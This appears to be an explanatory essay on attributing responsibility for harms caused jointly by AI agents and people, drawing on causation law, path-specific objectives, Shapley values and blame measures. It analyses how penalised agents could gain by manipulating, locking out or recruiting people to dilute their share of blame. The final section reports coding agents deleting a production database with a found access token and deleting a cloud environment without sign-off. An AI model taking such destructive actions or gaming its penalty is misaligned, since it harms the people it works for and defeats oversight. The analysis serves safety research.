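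Turner replied that the agent could restrict people in advance. If the agent locks the person out first, nobody is about to break the vase anyway, so the lock adds no vase-related penalty. If it then pushes the vase, the forecast contains an intact vase, and the penalty is again 0. An agent that locks the person out before starting work therefore gets the same penalty of 0 as a considerate agent that moves the vase to a spot where nobody will mind it.

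### When a human act breaks the chain of causation

Courts face a similar choice when one person prepares a harm and another carries it out. Hart and Honoré, whose work also led to the NESS test, argued that a free, deliberate and informed human act normally relieves the earlier person of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sets out their view in three steps:

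1. A cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm, or a necessary element of a sufficient set.
2. Among these conditions, only voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences count as causes. The rest are background.
3. Such an act or coincidence stops being the cause if another one comes between it and the harm.

In one of the entry's examples, a man lights a fuse to blow up a prison wall, knowing the explosion will kill a guard. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under the standard doctrine, the man who set the bomb did not legally cause the guard's death.

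The House of Lords applied the principle strictly in *Kennedy (No 2)*, in which a man supplied heroin to a user who injected it and died. A later judgment published by The National Archives quotes the Lords' answer on when such a supplier is guilty of manslaughter: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." The Lords also thought an earlier court was wrong to convict a man who held a belt round another user's arm as a tourniquet.

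Under this approach, a person who freely decides to break the pushed vase takes over responsibility for the damage, but a person who breaks it at gunpoint does not. An agent whose penalty followed this rule could still leave a hammer beside the vase and truthfully tell somebody who hates the vase where the hammer is, without being penalized. Criminal law has separate rules for people who help or encourage a crime. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on recent English cases, writers in Hart and Honoré's tradition see those rules as filling the gap left when a free choice breaks the chain of causation. The agent's penalty would need similar rules.

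It would also need a definition of "free". Turner asked for a way to distinguish, without value judgments, an agent that forces a person to break a vase at gunpoint from one whose action merely precedes the person's decision. The law doesn't provide one. Among the conditions the encyclopedia lists for breaking the causal chain are that the later person acted with great culpability, was a responsible agent, had a motive the defendant did not supply, and was not under pressure from threats, natural necessity or a sense of legal duty. Some of these are facts about the person's body or situation, but deciding whether someone was culpable or whether pressure went too far requires a moral judgment.

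The case of *Field* shows how hard it is to apply the test to manipulation. Field secretly drugged a man for months to make him doubt his sanity, hoping that he would kill himself. When that failed, Field encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, and he died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that the man's decision to drink was not informed because he didn't know that Field wanted him dead. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this reasoning strained, since the man knew that he was drinking whisky.

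The article prefers an approach from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that one person can cause another's voluntary act. The more expectable the second person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the chain. It also matters how strong a push the second person needed. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who asked Belgian doctors to end his life after his injuries proved untreatable. His request was deliberate and informed, but only an extreme injury could have brought him to make it, so on Feinberg's approach his death still belongs partly to her. (The jury did not convict her of murder.)

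An agent can't judge expectability by probability alone. A hungry customer will almost certainly eat the dish a waiter brings, but bringing it isn't manipulation. And a low probability doesn't excuse someone who deliberately exploits another person's weakness. *Novus Actus and Beyond* treats the final step as an evaluative judgment, which a court makes after it has established how the harm came about.

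Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that psychology experiments support Hart and Honoré's emphasis on abnormality and choice. But those experiments are evidence of how people assign causes, which could reflect a shared value judgment. Honoré gave a reason for the rule in an older entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* (2001). He argued that without a limit of this kind, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to every parent, teacher and doctor who made it possible, and people would lose the sense that their achievements are their own. This may be a good reason to limit human responsibility, but it has no bearing on what an agent will do to lower its penalty.

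### Removing the gain from influencing people

A designer can try to ensure that the agent gains nothing by changing what people do, instead of deciding which of their reactions to penalize the agent for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of causal models in which some variables are the agent's decisions and others are its rewards. An arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects.

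An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if setting X alone to the value it would have had under some other action would change the agent's expected reward. The paper relies on an earlier theorem, in which Everitt and others proved that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive over X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and from X to a reward.

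In Turner's example, a chain runs from the agent's push to the person's decision, then to the vase and the penalty. The diagram therefore admits an incentive to control the person. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, this means only that some model with these arrows contains the incentive, not that a particular policy has it or acts on it.

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. To remove the incentive to control a delicate variable Z, the designer rewards the agent for a path-specific effect, the part of an action's effect that travels along permitted routes:

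1. Choose a default action and work out the value that Z would have after it.
2. Let the agent's real action affect everything else, but hold Z at this default value.
3. Give the agent the reward that would result.

This deletes every arrow through which the agent's action could reach Z, directly or through the rest of the world, so by the theorem the agent has no incentive to control Z. The default value must not depend on what the agent does. A designer can set it by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or freezing Z at its present value.

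In the paper's simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, run ends | Reward 1, run ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, run ends |
| Push the person | Reward 0, person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

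An ordinary agent pushes the person off the short path and gets a reward of 10. The designer calculates the path-specific agent's reward as though the person were still on that path. The short path is then worth nothing even after a push, so the agent takes the long one and gets 1. With the penalty of 11 for pushing that a careful designer would want, the ordinary agent's behavior would have scored −1 and the path-specific agent's 1.

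Farquhar and colleagues also made the agent choose at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 counting the penalty for pushing. The agent takes advantage of these accidents and has no reason to help the person out of the river.

This calculation, which is not from the paper, applies the method to Turner's trade-off. A vase blocks a short route worth 10, the long route is worth 8, and a broken vase subtracts 3 if the penalty covers it. The person will leave the vase alone unless the agent talks them into breaking it.

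| What the agent does | Penalty covers reactions | Penalty exempts reactions | Person's decision held at its default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the long route | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Breaks the vase and takes the short route | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Talks the person into breaking it and takes the short route | 7 | 10 | 0 |

When the penalty exempts reactions, the agent isn't penalized for the broken vase but still benefits from the clear route. If the designer instead holds the person's decision at its default, the vase counts as still standing, so the agent can't benefit from persuading the person. It also gains nothing by locking the person out, because the person's actual decision no longer affects its score. As far as incentives are concerned, this approach avoids both sides of Turner's trade-off.

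*MONA* (2025) uses the same theorem to analyse a training method in which an agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval after each action, and nothing for what happens later. The paper proves that the agent has no control incentive over later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does. Those later states include people's reactions. But the agent keeps a control incentive over the approval itself, so it could still gain by influencing the overseer.

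### Influence without an incentive

Holding a person's decision at its default removes a reason for the agent to influence them, but the agent may still do so. If pushing the vase helps with the agent's task, and the person actually breaks it afterwards, the path-specific agent ignores the loss.

Farquhar and colleagues found such a gap in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks predicted what users would click on, and every ten steps copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. Users became more loyal to the service when they clicked, and more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, assuming that a service may properly win loyalty by serving people well.

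Without a path-specific objective, this selection rewards networks that make users' tastes more predictable. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences over 2,000 steps, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They left loyalty almost unaffected, as intended, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, because seeing a topic made users like it more. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

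The method therefore also needs the delicate part of the world to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove this. For example, a recommender might choose the articles that a user finds most interesting, and those articles might happen to radicalise the user. The designer could add a penalty for the resulting change in beliefs, but the agent's reward would then depend again on how its actions affect the person, which would restore its incentive to control the person.

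Estimating the objective is also difficult. When effects take more than one step, experiments can't identify it, because nobody can observe the world after one action together with the state a person would have been in after a different action. Designers then need a simulator or strong assumptions. They must also decide which parts of people's lives are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. The method therefore requires a judgment about where an agent may seek influence, though it doesn't require a definition of a free choice.

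An alternative is to attribute to the agent only the human acts it intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without referring to an inner state of mind. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn down the garage if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

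This definition separates the top two cases on Turner's list from the rest. An agent that wants a clear route and persuades a person to break the vase in its way intends the breakage, while an agent that merely provokes the person does not. A penalty limited to human acts that the agent intends would give the agent no reason to restrain people who react to it, but would also let the agent provoke them carelessly. The limit could not apply to the agent's direct effects, because damage like that to Alice's car is what a side-effect penalty is meant to prevent.

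Ward and colleagues prove that their graphical test for intention is the same as the test for a control incentive, and it has the same limitation. They describe a recommender that earns a reward of 1 if a user watches what it offers. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive, so offering either earns the full reward. The test can't distinguish the two, because in both cases the arrows run from the content to the user's watching and then to the reward. To tell them apart, the designer has to specify which of the user's responses should count, for example by imagining a user who isn't tempted by addictive content.

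*The Veto Variable* distinguishes earning a person's trust from capturing their decision by how the agent's influence reaches them. An agent earns trust if it affects the person's decision only through their accurate observation of its conduct. It captures the decision if it has a control incentive over what the person knows or decides, and acts on that incentive. Deceiving or threatening a user is capture. An honest sales pitch might also be capture if the agent makes it to obtain the decision.

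### Splitting an effect between people and the environment

A designer might still want to know how much of a loss travelled through other people. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, give a formula for this. They begin with a recorded run and ask how the outcome would have changed if one action had been different. Let Y(a, b) be the expected outcome if the action is a but everyone afterwards acts as they would have acted after b. If the real action was r and the alternative is s, then

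- total effect = Y(s, s) − Y(r, r)
- part carried by later actions = Y(r, s) − Y(r, r)
- part carried by the environment = Y(s, s) − Y(r, s)

The two parts add up to the total because Y(r, s) cancels. The more obvious measure of the environment's part changes the action but keeps everyone's later behaviour as it really was, which gives Y(s, r) − Y(r, r). The paper shows that this measure and the part carried by later actions don't generally add up to the total.

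In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Giving drugs to raise the blood pressure instead would have had an estimated 82% chance of leading to success. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37.4 come from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 44.6 from the change in the patient's condition.

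The same formula gives an odd answer for Turner's vase. (This calculation is not from the paper.) The vase breaks only if the agent pushes it within reach and the person strikes it, and the person strikes only after seeing the push. If the agent had left the vase alone, the number of broken vases would have been lower by 1. To find the part of this reduction carried by later actions, we keep the push but let the person behave as if it hadn't happened. The person then doesn't strike and the vase survives, so later actions account for the whole reduction and the environment's part is 0.

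But we could also change the environment first. If the agent leaves the vase alone and the person strikes anyway, the blow can't reach it, so the vase survives again. The environment then accounts for the whole reduction and the person for none. Both calculations add up correctly. The push and the decision were each necessary, so the order of subtraction determines which is credited with the reduction. The Shapley value averages over the orders, which would give each half.

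Even if everyone agreed on how to split an effect between people's choices and the environment, a designer would still have to decide which part to penalize. Penalizing the agent for the total effect gives it a reason to control people's responses, but penalizing it only for the environment's part lets it act through people without penalty.

In a test on a grid, a language model told two other agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers forced one of these agents to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model responded by sending that agent to a different destination. The method attributed all of the effect that passed through later actions to the agent that moved the object, and none to the language model, because instructions don't change the grid directly. A penalty based on these scores would miss the influence of an agent that only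 gives orders, but changing one of its orders and measuring the total effect would reveal it.

In the sepsis simulator, the researchers also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. They examined 8,728 alternative actions that would very probably have prevented a failed treatment. As trust increased, the share of the effect that passed through the clinician's later actions fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. This gives a factual measure of how independently a person acts, and it would stop an AI system from passing responsibility to somebody who merely approves its decisions. But a clinician who defers because the advice is good gets the same score as one whom the system has manipulated into deferring.

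## Dividing a joint outcome into shares

A compromise between counting people's reactions against an agent and leaving them out would be to count against it a fraction of any loss that it and a person cause together. To divide the loss, the agent's share and the person's share must add up to the whole.

But-for contributions don't always add up to the actual loss. If a heavy vase topples only because the agent and a person both push it, each accounts for the whole loss, so their contributions total two vases when only one broke. If they strike a light vase together and either blow alone would have broken it, each accounts for none of the loss, even though the vase broke.

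### How far each party was from being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern grade causes by how close each came to being decisive. If an event is an actual cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change, within the limits of that definition, for the outcome to depend on the event. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0.

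The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any one of the six could have reversed the result without anyone else switching, so k is 0 and each of the six has degree 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

For the heavy vase, the agent and the person each have degree 1. For the light vase, each has degree 1/2. Those halves happen to add up to 1, but the degrees of the six voters in the close election add up to 6, and those of the eleven in the landslide add up to 11/6. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. They also use it to check computer programs. If a program has to reach some condition at least once and does so in three states, each state has degree 1/3, and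 the program still meets the requirement if any two of them fail. The degree therefore measures how much backup there was rather than anyone's share of the outcome.

It also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern describe two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch, which collapses. They give each person 1/2, which would be correct if either load had been enough. But they set the porch's limit at 999 pounds, so both loads were necessary and each degree should be 1. To account for size, they suggest dividing a party's weight by the sum of that weight and the weights of whatever else would have to change for the party's contribution to be necessary. If either load was enough, this gives 0.9 and 0.1. If both were necessary, nothing else has to change, and each person still gets 1.

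Halpern later called the definition naive and listed some alternatives. One is 1/2^k, which falls faster as k grows. Another counts the ways a party could become decisive. Suppose one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. If voters can split their votes, the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under the original definition, and it would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000. But only three of the eight possible changes to the larger voter's votes would make the smaller voter decisive, so the second alternative gives 3/8.

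### Blame and what the agent believed

Degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her degree of responsibility would be 0.
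- Billy's rock will hit at the same moment as hers, which gives 1/2.
- Her rock will hit before Billy's, which gives 1.
- Billy isn't throwing, which also gives 1.

Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. An agent can also be fully responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. In the firing squad, a marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds a blank has responsibility 1 for the death and blame 0.

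A trainer who penalizes blame only when harm occurs can make the penalty too small. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a vase stands behind a curtain, and that pulling the curtain down would break it. If a broken vase counts as a loss of 1, the robot's blame for pulling the curtain is 0.1. If the trainer applies that penalty only when a vase breaks, and the robot's estimate is accurate, the average penalty is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a tenth of the average loss. A robot that looked first and saw the vase would get the full penalty of 1 for breaking it, so this rule penalizes a robot less for breaking a vase it didn't check for.

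One way to avoid this is to use the beliefs the agent should have had, and another is to use the beliefs someone would hold after the event. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used each of these, as well as the agent's actual beliefs beforehand. They illustrate the use of beliefs after the event with a farmer, Joe, who sprays insecticide and thereby raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying is one third. This is the lower bound on the probability of necessity for the same two rates, and it relies on the same assumption that the spray never prevents a cold. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so Joe's share of the damage is $100. He would pay this in 30% of cases, or $30 on average, which equals the extra cost his spraying imposes.

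Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, assign responsibility by what each party ought to have known. They consider an AI system that decides cases when it is confident and flags the rest for a person to decide. If the system makes a mistake that the person would have avoided, responsibility falls on the system and on whoever designed its rule for flagging cases. If the person would have made the same mistake, responsibility falls on the person when the system flagged the case, and on the system and the designer when it didn't. The standard deliberately departs from but-for causation, since flagging that last case would not have changed the outcome. A system trained only to reduce its own responsibility under this standard would flag almost everything.

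### Averaging over the order of arrival

Game theory offers a division that always adds up. Imagine that the parties to an outcome join one at a time, and record how much the loss grows as each one joins. A party's Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is its average contribution over every possible order. Let v(S) be the loss when only the parties in group S act. With n parties, the share of party i is

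the sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of parties in S. An agent A and a person P can arrive in only two orders, so

A's share = ½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and P) − v(P)]

For the heavy vase, v is 1 if both push and 0 otherwise, so the agent's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. For the light vase, v is 1 if either strikes it, so the agent's share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The person's share is also ½ in both cases.

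| | Heavy vase, each party | Heavy vase, total | Light vase, each party | Light vase, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for contribution | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley shares add up to the total damage, but an agent that joins in gets the same share for either vase, even though holding back would have saved only the heavy one.

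The Shapley value varies with the number of people involved. Chockler and Halpern were unhappy that their own measure assigns responsibility of degree 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each winning voter in a 100–99 election, where responsibility seems more spread out. The Shapley value gives 1 to the only voter and 1/100 to each of the hundred winning voters.

Mu and Najib extend this division to agents that choose their actions at random and whose actions have uncertain results. They need a value for v when some parties are outside the group, and they assume that those parties do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely. This is how, at their snowy junction, the first driverless car came to bear 0.64 and the second 0.24 when neither braked. If both cars keep to that behaviour, a crash is certain. If only the first does, and the second tries its best to stop, the chance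 is 0.6. If only the second does, it is 0.2, and if both try to stop, it is still 0.12. The first car's share is

½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

The two shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable risk, that parties with identical contributions get equal shares, and that a party whose behaviour makes no difference gets nothing. They then penalise each agent by subtracting a multiple of its share from its reward.

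By the same formula, a car that brakes has a share of 0 even if it slides into a crash. This gives each driver a sensible incentive to brake, but the first car's share also depends on what the second car does. If the second car brakes and the first doesn't, the first car's share falls from 0.64 to 0.48. An agent that could influence the other driver could therefore lower its own share by getting that driver to brake, even if it kept driving dangerously itself.

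### Four conditions that no rule can meet

Adding up turns out to conflict with rewarding better behaviour. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider a team of agents that share a reward. They want to divide the gap between the most the team could have earned and what it did earn. Four of the conditions they consider are:

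- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the gap.
- Symmetry: agents that make the same difference to every group get the same blame.
- Invariance: an agent that makes no difference to any group gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: if the others don't change, an agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that earns the team at least as much.

They prove that no rule satisfies all four. Their example has two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Any other pair of choices earns 0.9. The contradiction can be worked out as follows:

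1. Suppose both agents choose 0. The gap is 2 and the agents are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry give each of them a blame of 1.
2. The first agent switches to 1. The team now earns 0.9, and the gap shrinks to 1.1.
3. The second agent can't improve this result by itself. The first can close the whole gap alone by choosing 2, so the second adds nothing to what the first could do either. Invariance gives the second agent 0.
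4. Efficiency then gives the first agent 1.1. Its blame has gone up from 1, although it raised the team's reward from 0 to 0.9.

The Shapley value meets the first three conditions but fails the last. If the agent in this example wanted only to minimize its Shapley blame, it would choose 0 over 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same fault in a simulation where two agents steered a single figure across a grid and one could override the other. The overriding agent's Shapley blame was not lowest when it modeled its partner accurately and acted optimally on that model.

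Blaming each agent for the most it could have gained by changing its own behaviour satisfies every condition except efficiency. This method is a version of the but-for test and has the same defects. In a second simulation with four agents, it assigned more blame in total than the whole gap when any one agent could have fixed the problem, and no blame when fixing it required two agents.

As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called average participation. It splits what each possible group could have gained equally among the members who matter, then averages over all the groups. For the heavy vase, each party's share is 1/2, since either could have saved it alone. For the light vase, each share is only 1/6, since only the pair could have saved it. The rule never assigns more than the total loss, and it gives different shares for the two vases, but it may leave much of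 the loss unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that too little blame can itself encourage bad behaviour.

### What an agent charged a Shapley share would do

In 2018, Turner described the trade-off between restraining people and manipulating them, and guessed that any solution might use something equivalent to the Shapley value. The calculations below, which are not from the papers, test that guess. They initially assume that anyone outside the group does nothing.

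In the restaurant, the customer alone causes one loss by eating the dish. If the agent takes the dish away, the agent and the customer together cause no loss, and the agent alone causes none. The agent's share is then ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 1) = −½. If the agent doesn't take the dish, its share is 0. A penalty equal to the agent's share would therefore reward the agent by ½ for taking the dish away.

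Mu and Najib assume that anyone outside the group tries to prevent the loss. Under that assumption, an agent that leaves the dish alone has a share of ½, because it could have taken the dish, and the customer has the other half. An agent that takes the dish has a share of 0. The agent again gains ½ by interfering, and a rule against negative charges wouldn't prevent this because neither charge is negative.

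With idle outsiders, such a rule removes the reward as long as the agent has done no damage itself. If the agent has also broken an egg, its share of the combined losses is 1 when the customer eats the dish and ½ when the agent takes it. The designer would have to apply the cutoff to the egg and the dish separately, as with the earlier penalties based on an inaction baseline.

Turner's own examples give these shares, again with idle outsiders:

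| What happens to the vase | Agent's Shapley share |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks it | 1 |
| The agent talks a person into breaking it | 1/2 |
| The agent pushes it within reach, and a person breaks it | 1/2 |
| The agent pushes it within reach but locks the person out | 0 |
| A person is about to break it, and the agent blocks the person | −1/2 |

Under the Shapley value, an agent that wants the vase broken can halve its penalty by persuading somebody else to break it, and an agent that has moved the vase can avoid its penalty by locking the person out. Turner wanted to remove both incentives, but they remain at half strength. Raising the weight β would strengthen both.

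The charge also shrinks as more parties take part. Suppose n parties strike a vase at once, and any one blow would have broken it. In every possible order of arrival, only the first party adds to the loss, and each party is first in 1/n of the orders, so each share is 1/n. If the full charge is 1 and breaking the vase would save an agent 0.2, the agent will go around the vase when acting alone. If five others strike at the same time, its charge falls to about 0.17 and it joins in. The degree of responsibility is also 1/n here, because the agent's blow becomes decisive only when the other n − 1 are removed.

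An agent could try to bring this about by recruiting the other five. If the calculation counts only the blows, recruiting works. If it also counts the invitation, and nobody would have come without it, removing the agent removes every blow, and its share goes back to 1. But another kind of recruitment lowers the agent's share even when the calculation counts everything the agent did. Suppose the agent passes an order through four go-betweens to a person who breaks the vase, and any of them could have refused. The loss occurs only when all six parties take part, so each has a share of 1/6. Adding another go-between reduces it to 1/7. Adding go-betweens doesn't lower the degree of responsibility, which is 1 for each party because each was decisive.

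Shares shrink like this because they must add up to a single loss. That requirement makes sense when the purpose is to compensate an owner. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and dividing the loss by their degrees of responsibility would have each pay $50. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often works differently. A second wrongdoer doesn't reduce the first one's responsibility, and if Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

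A trainer has no owner to compensate, so it can penalize every party for the whole loss, as the penalty for actual causes does. The agent then can't reduce its penalty by acting with others or through intermediaries, provided that each party counts as a cause under the test. Full penalties make agents too cautious in some joint tasks. If two robots would each gain 0.75 from a job that breaks one vase, and each would receive a penalty of 1, both would refuse the job even though their combined gain of 1.5 exceeds the loss of 1.

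### Whether causation comes in degrees

These formulas might be rough attempts to measure a real quantity: how much each party caused the outcome. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that no such quantity exists for particular events, but they accept that smoking may be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity across a whole population.

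Baron and colleagues mainly respond to an argument based on how we assign responsibility. People reasonably hold one wrongdoer more responsible than another, and many philosophers think this makes sense only if one was more of a cause. Baron and colleagues reply that other differences of degree can explain these judgments. In a case they take from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid at a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the water, none of the second's does, and only a drop of the third's does. The first is more culpable than the third because he caused more pollution, and we don't need to add that he was more of a cause of it. Similarly, if one director loses a company a million dollars through ordinary carelessness and another loses it a hundred thousand through gross negligence, we can compare the losses or the negligence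 directly.

They generalize this by "cutting out the middleman". Anyone who says that one event was more of a cause than another must explain why. The explanation might be that the event made the outcome more probable, or that the outcome was less likely without it. That explanation can justify the difference in responsibility by itself, without the claim about degrees of causation.

Baron and colleagues admit that this shows only that we can do without degrees of causation. They argue that we should do without them because no single measure of causation could do everything people want it to do. Suppose one author of a joint paper had the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. The idea was the most necessary contribution, while the hours perhaps came closest to being sufficient. The co-authors may owe the most gratitude to the author who had the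 idea and still expect her to do the revisions, since she has done the least work.

Nor, they argue, can we combine the measures into an overall ranking. They rely on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 about combining voters' preferences. Applied to causes, it sets four conditions on the method of combination:

- It works for any pattern of underlying rankings.
- If every measure ranks one cause above another, so does the overall ranking.
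- The comparison between two causes doesn't depend on how either compares with a third.
- No single measure always decides the result.

With three or more causes to rank, no method that takes only rankings as input can meet all four conditions and always produce a complete and consistent order.

The philosophers they criticize could reply in several ways. Alex Kaiserman, as Baron and colleagues describe his view, already agrees that an event either is a cause or isn't. He holds that several events can cause an outcome collectively, much as several people surround a tree, and that some can contribute more than others. He also accepts that contributions can be measured in different ways, and that which measure is best depends on its use. Baron and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear why all these measures should count as degrees of causation. Kaiserman could answer that someone with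 one purpose needs only one measure, and that Arrow's theorem is no obstacle to someone who doesn't want to combine several.

Sara Bernstein holds that we need a theory of degrees of causal contribution to understand moral responsibility. She could reply that explaining a quantity doesn't abolish it, just as temperature still comes in degrees after physicists explained it by the motion of molecules. She could also question the use of Arrow's theorem, which applies to rankings. Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are numbers on a common scale, and a weighted average of them satisfies all four of the theorem's conditions.

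The difficulty with that reply is that nothing about the events determines how to weight necessity against sufficiency. Suppose one event scores 0.9 for necessity and 0.2 for sufficiency, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second event scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.55. If necessity counts three times as much as sufficiency, the first scores higher, at 0.725 to 0.55.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees propose a measure of causation for outcomes with several parallel causes. Roughly, an event is more of a cause if it plays a part in more of the separate ways in which the outcome came about. They could argue that degrees of causation can't be explained here as degrees of something else, because the quantity that varies is itself a count of causal relations. Baron and colleagues could answer that an event can take part in more causings, just as it can cause more pollution,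 without any one causing being a matter of degree.

A trainer can test what a formula makes an agent do without settling this dispute. The advice to ask how much damage each party caused is also useful when the damage can be divided. If ten vases break and the agent broke three by itself, it is penalized for those three. A single vase that two parties break together can't be divided this way. Baron and colleagues accept that the same is true of a death with two killers, and suggest looking at some other feature, such as who hit the victim harder. But a robot penalized according to the force of its blow would learn to hit the vase just hard enough to break it. Baron and colleagues prefer to ask how the blow changed the chance of the outcome. For a single loss, this brings the trainer back to the probability of necessity, which can take a wide range of values given the same data.

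## Tracing a loss after an AI agent and people have both acted

The worked cases so far assume that somebody knows the causal model, including who struck the vase and how hard a blow would break it. After a language-model agent deletes a company's data, investigators have to work out the model from logs and the statements of people who may be partly at fault.

### A deleted database and an outage

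PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the database those firms relied on. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, erased the database and its backups in nine seconds with one command to Railway, which hosted both. Crane blamed both the agent and Railway.

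In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. The agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token worked like a password and gave access to the whole account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, during which anyone could have cancelled it, but the route the agent used carried it out at once. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that route.

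On these facts, the loss required the agent's command, an accessible token powerful enough to carry it out, and a system that deleted data immediately. Each was a but-for cause, like each push on the heavy vase.

There is much less agreement about an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The *Financial Times*, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cited four people familiar with the 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud systems, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It adds that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, that only a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions went down, and that the newspaper's report of a second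 outage is false. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

Both accounts could be true, since the outage required both Kiro's choice to delete the environment and permissions that let it proceed without asking. Amazon's remark about other tools doesn't remove Kiro from the causes. As Gizmodo replied, Kiro made this error, even though a person could have made the same one. The remark matters to the but-for test only if somebody really would have deleted the environment by hand. Even then, Kiro would be an actual cause, because it acted first.

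Amazon's own explanation also depends on whether reviewers would have approved the deletion if Kiro had needed two signatures, and nobody has published that information. If they would have approved it, the extra permissions made no difference to the outcome and fail the but-for test. The permissions are still an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, because if we hold fixed the fact that nobody signed anything and take away the extra permissions, the deletion does not go ahead.

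| What would have happened otherwise | Is Kiro's choice a but-for cause? | Are the extra permissions a but-for cause? | Actual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers would have refused, and nobody else would have deleted the environment | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Reviewers would have approved | Yes | No | Both |
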